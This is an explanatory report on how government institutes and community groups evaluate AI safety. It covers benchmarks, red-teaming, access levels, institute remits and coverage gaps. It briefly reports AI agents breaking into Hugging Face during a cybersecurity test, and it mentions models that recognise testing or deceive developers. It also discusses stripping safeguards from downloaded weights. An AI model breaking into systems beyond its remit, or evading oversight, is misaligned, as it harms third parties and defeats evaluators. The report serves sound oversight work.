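# Community-run and government-run evaluation of AI safety

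## Who tests AI systems for safety from outside the developers

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it responds to requests for harmful help, or how well its protections withstand attack. AI developers run many of these tests themselves, but outside groups do similar work. In community-run evaluation, academics, volunteers, non-profit organisations and crowds of testers organise testing in the open, with no government or developer in charge. In government-run evaluation, a state body carries out or directs the testing. A group of government institutes does this work, the first of which the United Kingdom set up in November 2023.

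### What a safety evaluation consists of

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud. She writes 200 requests for such help, sends each one to the model once, and counts an answer as compliance if it contains at least one step that a fraudster could use. The model complies with 14 requests, a compliance rate of 7 per cent. If she also counted answers that give vague or partial help, the total for the same model might rise to 30, or 15 per cent.

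A benchmark, like this one, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The harness is the software that gives the model the tasks and any tools it needs, then scores its answers. When there are too many answers for people to read, evaluators often have another model, called an automated judge, score them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's process, in which domain experts write a rubric, the judge applies it, and staff calibrate the judge against human experts' scores. Automated tests need few enough resources that evaluators can run them on many topics, but the institute warns against making strong claims from automated results alone, because the tests do not mirror real use and the grading can go wrong.

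Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system misbehave. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, whereas a red-teamer adapts to what the model does. The institute's experts sometimes work through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, and sometimes start from an open goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. Red-teaming takes much more human effort than a benchmark, so it covers fewer subjects, and the institute usually tests each scenario only once. It can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is little evidence that there is none, since someone more skilled or patient might have succeeded.

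The success rate here also depends on how successes are counted. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. (Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that a developer adds to stop harmful use.) If each harmful behaviour came from one attempt, about 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, but the safeguards of all 22 models failed at least once. For an organisation that expects determined attackers, those failures matter more than the low rate, because an attacker can keep trying.

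In an agent test, the model gets tools and a goal and must carry out a series of actions on its own. One common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, which allows automatic scoring. Longer versions simulate a whole network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in the UK institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. These results are good evidence that both models can complete the attack, but weak evidence about which is better at it, since Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference.

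Agent scores also depend on the harness settings and on how much text the model is allowed to process. In a separate set of cyber tasks, the institute capped this at 2.5 million tokens, or word fragments, per task. Even with the cap, both models came close to a perfect score on the longest tasks, and the institute's researchers said that without it, success rates would be too high for their usual measure to work.

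### First, second and third parties

Evaluators sort tests by the tester's relation to the developer, which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a spectrum. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In second-party evaluation, it contracts someone else to do so, and in third-party evaluation, the tester is independent of the developer. Second-party evaluation is best taken to include testers whom the developer invites without paying, since the developer still decides whether the test happens.

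It is not obvious whether a government institute counts as a second or a third party. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) lists the UK institute as a second party, alongside OpenAI's own network of red-teamers, while the institute calls itself a third-party evaluator. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the test. The institute needs the developer to give it access to an unreleased model, but it can test a publicly available model without the developer's permission. The same is true of university groups and non-profits, so it makes more sense to classify each test than each organisation.

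Outside testing is useful partly because general-purpose AI systems are so widely used. Longpre estimated in 2025 that they reached about a billion people in tens of languages, and doubted that internal teams had a fluent speaker of each. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, notes that thousands of people are willing to test these systems, far more than any company employs or contracts. It adds that outsiders bring backgrounds and disciplines that developers lack, and have no commercial tie to the result. Longpre and colleagues add that outside researchers can respond quickly to new problems.

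Developers also have a conflict of interest in evaluating their own systems. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. Even if a company with that much control publishes an honest evaluation, readers have no way to tell it from a flattering one.

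These arguments explain why outsiders could find problems that insiders miss, but they don't establish how often this happens. In-house teams have deeper access to the system and know more about it. Longpre treats the three kinds of testing as complementary. The UK institute considers the science too young for an outside test to certify a system as safe.

An evaluator can work outside the company and still not be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their resources. They must also have the means to run and repeat the tests, and an institution that will last long enough to continue the work. For example, a university team may be free to publish whatever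 it likes but fail the third condition when its computing credits expire.

How much an outside tester can learn also depends on access to the model. With black-box access, a tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also shows its internal workings, such as its weights, the numbers set during training. Adan and colleagues cite research that found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits. If a model fails a task, for instance, a tester may not be able to tell from its outputs whether it lacks the ability or is withholding it. Developers rarely give outsiders white-box access to their commercial models, but some publish their models' weights. A doctoral student with the computers to run such a model can inspect it as closely as a state institute can.

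### The community side

The open community includes different kinds of organisation. Some build shared tools. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that began with online volunteers, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that anyone can use to run a large collection of benchmarks on a model of their choice. Academic groups more often investigate a particular system. Longpre and colleagues describe one such audit from 2026, in which outside researchers tested LinkedIn's ranking of job candidates for gender and racial bias. Their findings complemented the company's internal evaluations.

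Volunteer coalitions bring together people from different institutions. In EvalEval, short for "evaluating evaluations", researchers study how evaluations work and try to improve them. Adan and colleagues cite Masakhane, an African-led community that works on language technology, as their example of research under local control. Its work matters for safety testing because a benchmark in English is weak evidence of how a model responds in Hausa or Kiswahili.

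In crowdsourced red-teaming, many people test the same system. At the Generative Red Team 2 event, held at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 in 2024, participants received documents describing the model's purpose and what was in scope. They had to demonstrate flaws with statistically valid evidence, a stricter standard than a single alarming screenshot. An independent panel settled disputes over their reports.

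Public leaderboards rank models. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The votes measure preference, so safety affects the ranking only as far as voters reward it. Finally, some non-profit evaluators have professional staff. The best known, METR, measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, based on how long a skilled person would need.

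Several of these efforts are community-run only in a loose sense. Chatbot Arena began as a university project but is now run by a company, and the people who vote have no say over the method. No government or developer runs METR, but its own employees design and run its tests, and it examines unreleased models with the developer's permission. At DEF CON, the organisers set the scope and the participants looked for flaws. EleutherAI's harness and the volunteer coalitions are more community-run, because contributors can change the tests themselves.

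### The government side

Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, define an AI safety institute as a specialised, state-backed body that evaluates AI systems, does safety research and passes information between governments, companies and academics. They trace the model to a British taskforce of April 2023. The institutes' names have changed often enough to cause confusion, most of all in the United States. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American body was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name may not mean a new subject, because an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response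 Practices* explains.

| Jurisdiction | Current name | Start | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | CAISSI (first the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI) | Announced November 2023 | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
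| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Early 2024 | State-backed institute |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Part of the Digital Trust Centre, at a public university |
| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission; implements the AI Act |
| Kenya | AI Safety Institute | Network member since 2024 | State institute |

Most of these bodies can test a model but cannot forbid its release. The UK institute neither approves nor bans models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. It also has no legal power to make companies share a model and depends on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Its remit has narrowed towards security since it was renamed. Developers in the United States have also submitted models voluntarily.

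The EU is the main exception because evaluators in Brussels work in the same organisation as enforcers, unlike those in London. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) cites Article 92 of the AI Act as the basis for evaluations by the AI Office and by third-party evaluators. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

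The institutes also work together through an international network, which governments launched at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November and have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members' roles differ. Kenya, the only African member, wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a joint exercise in 2025, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models.

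Some American states are creating independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations earn this status but does not require developers to use them. Illinois had already gone further in July 2026, requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028.

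### Where the two sides overlap

Government and community evaluation already overlap. For example, civil servants built Inspect, the UK institute's harness, with public money and published the code. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. Outside contributors write tests for it in a shared collection called Inspect Evals, which institute staff can also run. A non-profit and a state institute may therefore reach the same result partly because they share software, and a fault in that software could distort both results.

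So it is not enough to know which kind of body ran a test. Anyone who relies on a finding should ask:

- What exactly did the evaluators test? Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting examined, and that an updated model needs a fresh assessment.
- What access did they have, and for how long? A refusal that a tester sees through a public chat window may come from a filter around the model and not from the model itself.
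- Who paid, and could the payer or the developer change or delay the report?
- Can someone else repeat the test? That requires the tasks, the harness settings and a model that is still available.
- Did anyone check it? In February 2026 the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber task AI systems can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and it has compared its cyber estimates with a doubling time of about 4.2 months from METR's work on software tasks. The agreement is reassuring, but the tasks differ, so it is not a replication.
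- Did the evaluators publish the result in full? Raconteur counted only two detailed evaluations from the UK institute, while the 22 models in the safeguard figures were anonymous, so a buyer could not learn from those figures which of them had resisted best.

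## Choosing which risks, models and languages to test

Before anyone writes a test, someone has to choose which risks, models and languages it will cover, and whether to test before release, after release or while people are using the system. Good work later cannot make up for a poor choice. For example, a hospital can't use a test of a chatbot's hacking skills, however well made, to find out whether the chatbot gives worse advice in Urdu. Government institutes and the open community make these choices differently, and some risks get little attention from either.

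### What government institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, set out its priorities in May 2025 in *Our Research Agenda*. It works on six kinds of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skills that are useful in research but that someone could also misuse
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that act without proper human oversight
- societal resilience, or how society copes as AI spreads
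- human influence, including manipulation and deception

AISI prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially where the most advanced models make them worse. It also considers whether a government-backed body is best placed to do the work. By the time of the agenda, it had built more than 80 automated cyber tests and a set of 50 tasks on whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. Its tests of criminal misuse were simpler. AISI sent models many rewordings of requests for help with crime, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that these misuse tests covered only text and single prompts.

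AISI's publications follow the same priorities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on research into more than 30 systems. Of the 37 pages between the report's introduction and conclusion, 22 cover chemistry, biology, cyber, safeguards and loss of control. Another eight cover effects on society, such as political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots.

AISI's website lists 41 posts for 2026, up to 26 October. Ten have "cyber" in the title, including evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, jointly with the American institute, the Chinese model Kimi K3. Two are labelled as chemistry and biology, and two as human influence. No title on the full list, which goes back to February 2024, mentions bias, discrimination or privacy.

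These counts measure what AISI publishes, not what it tests. AISI keeps the details of its dual-use science work out of the agenda, so the count of two posts probably understates its work on chemistry and biology. The lack of posts on bias is more informative, because AISI has no obvious security reason to keep such work secret.

### How the remits changed in 2025

The UK technology department announced AISI's new name on 14 February 2025 in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects include AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Fortune (2025) reported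 that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted the focus had been on security from the start.

The institute's stated remit did shrink. The remit Rishi Sunak gave it in 2023 had included bias and misinformation, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. A change in the published testing is harder to see, because the institute's first technical post, in May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, agents and safeguards. The government seems to have dropped a subject that the institute had hardly published on. The institute still does some work on misinformation, and in September 2025 it published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

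The US institute's focus changed in June 2025, when it became CAISI. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign systems as well as American ones. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with using national security to justify censorship and regulation. Congress may narrow the focus further. Kalkar and colleagues describe a federal discussion draft from June 2026 under which CAISI would license private bodies to audit leading models for catastrophic risks.

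Britain plans to put new money into the same subjects. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government plans to give AISI another £120 million and spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab.

Critics of the British change objected both to what the institute gave up and to what it took on. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute, an American research group, criticised the partnership with the defence laboratory in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It argued that using leading AI models in defence creates security risks of its own, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities.

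Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, raises the separate problem of who sets the remit. Ministers created the institute without legislation, and by his count its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. He rates its legitimacy as "strained", the third of four grades. He acknowledges that the grade is his own judgement, but the record shows that ministers could change the remit without a vote in Parliament. Anyone who relies on the institute to cover a particular risk therefore has reason to check that it still does.

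### What outside researchers test

The best evidence on community testing concerns social harms, including the bias that AISI has set aside. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined who reports on these harms and in how much detail. Working through the EvalEval coalition, they collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources published after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 contained results from both.

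Annotators scored how much detail the reports gave on each of seven topics, from 0 (not covered) to 3 (enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation). A 1 meant a vague mention, and a 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. Third parties gave more detail on every topic.

The developers' scores in the table below come from weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models released each quarter. Their overall average is 0.56, which is lower than the figure of 0.77, probably because that figure also counts what developers published after release.

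| Topic | Developers' release reports (0 to 3) | What third parties contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Often the most thorough analysis |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | Often the most thorough analysis |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Often the most thorough analysis |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Limited without developers' data |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | Limited without developers' data |
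| Privacy | 0.28 | More detail than developers, but reliable methods are scarce |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | Very little |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how well outsiders cover the field. A developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. But the researchers found third-party papers, all peer-reviewed, by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias seems to have lost no marks for ignoring privacy. The scores are good evidence that outsiders give more detail on the topics they study, but not that they have studied most models. The scores also measure reporting rather than quality, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A company's careful but unpublished test would score zero, even though a poor test could score three if it was fully described.

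To find out why developers report so little, the team interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee from a for-profit company said that evaluations often happen only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or meet a legal requirement. The same person said that companies play down bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets more attention, partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker.

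Ten people are too few to show how common these motives are, but the reporting figures are consistent with what they said about the environment. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Developers had reported these costs before, so a lack of methods does not explain the fall. Privacy is different because there are still few good ways to measure it.

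The study cannot show whether governments or communities test more broadly. It excludes joint reports by developers and AISI, METR or Apollo Research because those reports deal with other risks, such as biosecurity. The exclusion reflects a division of labour in which state institutes and a few specialist non-profits test for severe misuse and loss of control, while academics do most of the outside work on social harms.

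### Which models get the attention

Researchers also mostly test models from a few companies. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) gathered more than 200,000 published results into a shared format, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems, excluding human scores. American models dominate, especially OpenAI's GPT series.

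Yet the 25 most-tested models account for only about a quarter of the results. On these round numbers, they average about 2,000 results each, compared with about seven for the remaining models. A buyer who finds a lesser-known model in the collection may therefore have very little evidence about it, and perhaps none about its safety.

Batzner and colleagues warn that the availability of data biases their coverage. Suppose a team tests ten models for leaks of personal data and publishes only the four cases in which it found one. Anyone who counts published results will conclude that every tested model leaks, although the true figure is 40 per cent. The collection can also lack any results for a risk, perhaps because nobody tested for it, someone kept the result private, or nobody has added the paper that reports it. Collecting another 200,000 results from the same places would not remove this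 bias. The collection is therefore useful for finding out which subjects get published attention, but it is poor evidence of how often AI systems are unsafe.

Governments also favour prominent models, but for a different reason. They look for the most dangerous capabilities, which tend to appear first in the most advanced systems. In a statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister said AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". In 2026 AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But both are leading models, and a small model inside a school's homework app is unlikely to meet AISI's criteria.

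A lack of access to models can prevent evaluators from carrying out any of these choices. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, but that a month earlier no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

### Languages and stages of use

The summaries of AISI's 41 posts from 2026 mention only one test in several languages, RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. It covers five languages, in both text and speech. AISI's research on crime concentrates on activity that could harm UK citizens, so its emphasis on English is understandable. Because of that emphasis, a good result may not apply to people elsewhere.

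Community groups can recruit testers who speak the language and know the place. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content is easier to define and measure once the tester has settled on a cultural background. But another said that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation, and third parties mostly test American models, followed by Chinese ones. Translating an English benchmark is cheap, but the translation may miss local insults, scams or laws. Scoring can also fail, as institutes found in Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu in joint tests of models.

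Government institutes and a few non-profits sometimes test a model before its release, while most community testing happens afterwards, on the public version.

Much less testing covers systems in use. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on deployment, such as effects on inequality and trust. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what tasks agents do, and reports that more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. This kind of research can reveal a new risk, but an employer cannot use it to find out whether its own hiring system is fair. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the organisations using a system hold the information about its effects, if anyone collects it.

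### Catastrophic and everyday risks

Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluation policy concentrates too much on catastrophes. One of their examples is a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. The bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or loss of control over a model. The threshold is at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool could unfairly reject thousands of applicants and still fall far below that threshold.

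The Illinois audit law and the two federal proposals examined also concentrate on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot scheme, from May 2026, is broader. Up to five approved organisations will assess whole AI systems, not just the models inside them, against state standards for risk and harm.

They argue that harm can depend on how a model is used. An organisation might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening might need an independent evaluation. Testing the model alone can't distinguish between these uses. They also fear that the imbalance will reinforce itself. If the money goes to questions about leading models, evaluators will develop skills and methods for those questions, and employers and public services will still lack the evidence they need. Some of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from a wider market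 for evaluations.

The strongest reason for governments to specialise in severe risks is that few other bodies can test for them. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators need to know which information is dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret. AISI can draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. Evaluators also have to protect the test, since a detailed set of questions and answers could help an attacker, so a volunteer project cannot safely publish it for anyone to inspect. By contrast, a university team can study gender bias without a security clearance. Severe harms may also be impossible to reverse, which justifies looking for them even if they are unlikely.

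This is a good reason for state institutes to test for catastrophic risks, but others won't necessarily cover the remaining risks. Academics cannot make a company disclose how it treats its data labellers, and Reuel and colleagues found very little on that subject from anyone. AISI also does some work that doesn't need secrecy and that a university could do, such as its research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

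The two categories also overlap, since AISI works on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are everyday crimes. The neglected area is therefore smaller than "everyday harm" suggests, and consists mainly of discrimination, privacy, working conditions and poor service in particular settings. It would be reasonable to keep AISI's priorities and give these subjects to a regulator with powers to demand information. Until then, an organisation that deploys a system has to find out for itself what nobody has tested.

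### Drawing up a coverage grid

A simple grid can help with this:

1. List the risks down the side, describing each as something that could happen to someone. AISI's six areas and the seven social topics above are a good start, because neither list is enough on its own.
2. Put the planned uses across the top. Treat a different language, group of users or set of tools as a separate use.
3. In each cell, record who ran a test, on which version of the model, when and in what language. Mark it as partial if the version or setting differs from your own.
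4. Mark every remaining cell as unknown. An empty cell does not mean that the system is safe.
5. Decide which unknown cells could do the most harm in your setting, and commission tests for those first.

The grid below applies these steps to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It is a first pass because it uses only AISI's list of posts and the Every Eval Ever paper. A buyer would then search Anthropic's report, the full Every Eval Ever collection and the academic literature. "Lead" means a study that may have included this model.

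| Risk | Coding or research agent | Public chatbot | Sifting job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts against its user's intentions | Partial: UK institute's alignment tests | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gets the work wrong | Partial: CORE-Bench Hard | Unknown | Unknown |
| Helps with a cyber-attack | Lead: UK institute's simulated networks | Unknown | Not relevant |
| Denies being an AI | Not relevant | Lead: RealityTest | Not relevant |
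| Discriminates between groups | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Leaks personal data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Both partial entries need qualification. AISI ran its alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of the model, so a buyer would need to know what Anthropic changed afterwards. CORE-Bench Hard is an academic benchmark that tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Batzner and colleagues used it to compare two harnesses, the software that runs around a model, with Opus 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1. Switching harness substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's. A company that uses a different harness should therefore expect a different result.

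The leads also need checking against the full papers. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, but its summary does not name the models, and neither does the summary of RealityTest. If Opus 4.5 is missing from the full papers, those cells become unknown.

An employer who wants to use the model to screen job applications would test for discrimination first. The outside audit of LinkedIn's candidate ranking could suggest a method, but it tested a different system. Whether this model discriminates will stay unknown until someone tests it with the employer's own instructions and realistic applications.

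## Getting access to the model

An evaluator needs only an account to test a public chatbot. To test an unreleased model, she needs the developer's consent and may also need the US government's, as seems to have happened to the British government in September 2026. Her access limits what she can honestly claim afterwards, so it makes sense to start with the claim she wants to be able to make and then work out what access it requires.

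### Six levels of access

| Access | Claims it can support | Who usually gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product gave harmful answers in ordinary use | Anyone with an account |
| Research credits | How often it does so, including rarer failures | Academics and non-profits that apply |
| Downloadable weights | What the model can do once someone strips its safeguards, and some of how it works inside | Anyone with enough computing power, if the developer publishes the weights |
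| Pre-release version | A weakness exists, while the developer can still fix it before launch | Government institutes and a few invited non-profits |
| Version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | Government institutes and selected specialists |
| Internals, documents and staff | Whether the developer's own account of its risks holds up | A few specialist non-profits, by agreement |

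The order is rough, since downloaded weights reveal more of a model's workings than an interface to an unreleased model does.

A public account is the right access for testing the product that people use, with its filters in place. A test that finds no failures proves little unless the sample is large. If 200 test requests produce no harmful answers, the true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 5,000 requests without a failure, that upper limit drops to about 0.06 per cent. Few students can pay for thousands of long conversations with a leading model, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers free credits. The credits let researchers run more tests but don't give them deeper access to the model, and the developer chooses who receives them.

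Only downloadable weights give everyone the same access. A volunteer and a state institute can download the same file without applying to anyone, and the developer can't cut either off by closing an account. Both can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then measure what it can do. An attacker could do the same, so this is a realistic test of the worst case. However, the largest models need expensive specialised hardware, so some people who can download them can't run them. The download also leaves out the company's safety records and usually its training data. If testers find something dangerous, the developer can't recall the copies.

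Pre-release access gives the developer time to act on a finding. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. Non-profits get such access too. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. It named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers.

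Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. For example, a tester with three days may have to drop the slowest tests, such as long agent tasks, even if those matter most.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows which questions it can answer, including those it would normally refuse. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous and answers the other five correctly. The tester can't tell whether it could have answered the other 95. If the developer then supplies a version without refusal training or filters, and that version gets 80 of the 100 right, she can conclude that the model is able to provide dangerous information and that its safeguards block most direct requests for it. Without that version, she might wrongly conclude that the model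 couldn't answer the questions, which would matter if someone later found a way around the safeguards.

### What testers learn from inside a company

Some risks don't show up in a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures. An outsider can't learn from a model's answers whether its developer monitors every internal use of it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, in which case their outputs alone are a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere.

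Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this kind of inside work, but METR's reviews support the basic point. To review Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers also shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

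With that access, an evaluator can disagree with a developer's assessment of its own risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, meaning AI that does much of the work of building better AI. Someone with only a public account would have had little basis for either judgement.

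Even with this much access, evaluators may not be able to settle a question. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must take more of the conclusion on trust.

### Testing without permission

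Most community researchers work with public versions of models, and the terms of service can make ordinary safety testing a breach of contract. To find out whether a chatbot will write malware, a researcher has to ask it for malware, perhaps hundreds of times, disguising the request in many different ways. Her requests look like a criminal's to the company's abuse monitors. If the company closes her account, she loses access halfway through the study and may be unable to check her earlier results.

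Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers, none of which fully protected outside researchers. Their terms exposed safety researchers to bans and legal action. The reviewers noted that researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software have better protection, including voluntary promises from companies and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

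Several of the same researchers had proposed a safe harbour in 2024. Developers would promise not to sue people who tested in good faith and followed rules for disclosing what they found. They would also stop closing these researchers' accounts, or at least offer a fair appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support that March. The main difficulty is deciding who is acting in good faith, since a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Universities or non-profits could vouch for people in advance, although this would favour researchers who already have an institution's support.

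In July 2023, several developers promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. By February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research or gave researchers firm protection. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues backed safe harbours in their report for California's governor.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since put more effort into testing by invitation. In 2025, both ran bounty programmes in which selected researchers tried to get past the companies' protections against biological misuse. A bounty programme helps only the researchers who join it, and only with the tests it covers. An independent researcher who wants to study something else, such as racial bias or advice on self-harm, should still read the terms and ask for written permission before sending the first prompt.

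### The American and British agreements

Government institutes avoid this problem by signing agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These allow government evaluators to test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). For tests related to national security, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

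The agreements also cover testing in classified settings with the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the government. This lets weapons specialists use secret knowledge in their tests, but outsiders may never see the questions, the scores or even the conclusion.

The government says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. That figure alone doesn't show how many different models the centre tested, how many had their safeguards removed, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

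The terms can also change with the government. The three agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the centre renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the White House's AI Action Plan. A developer that signs up to help with one set of priorities may later end up working on different ones.

Companies also give Britain's AISI access voluntarily. CEPA reports that AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release. AISI has no legal powers, so it has to be useful to the companies. It can offer them information they don't have about national security threats and warn them of weaknesses before the public finds them. It also hired people from leading AI companies, which CEPA says helped build trust. The arrangement worked well enough that AISI was the only body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's original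 Claude Mythos model, and it published an evaluation within a week.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026, but only for a set of approved American partners. AISI was not among them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report.

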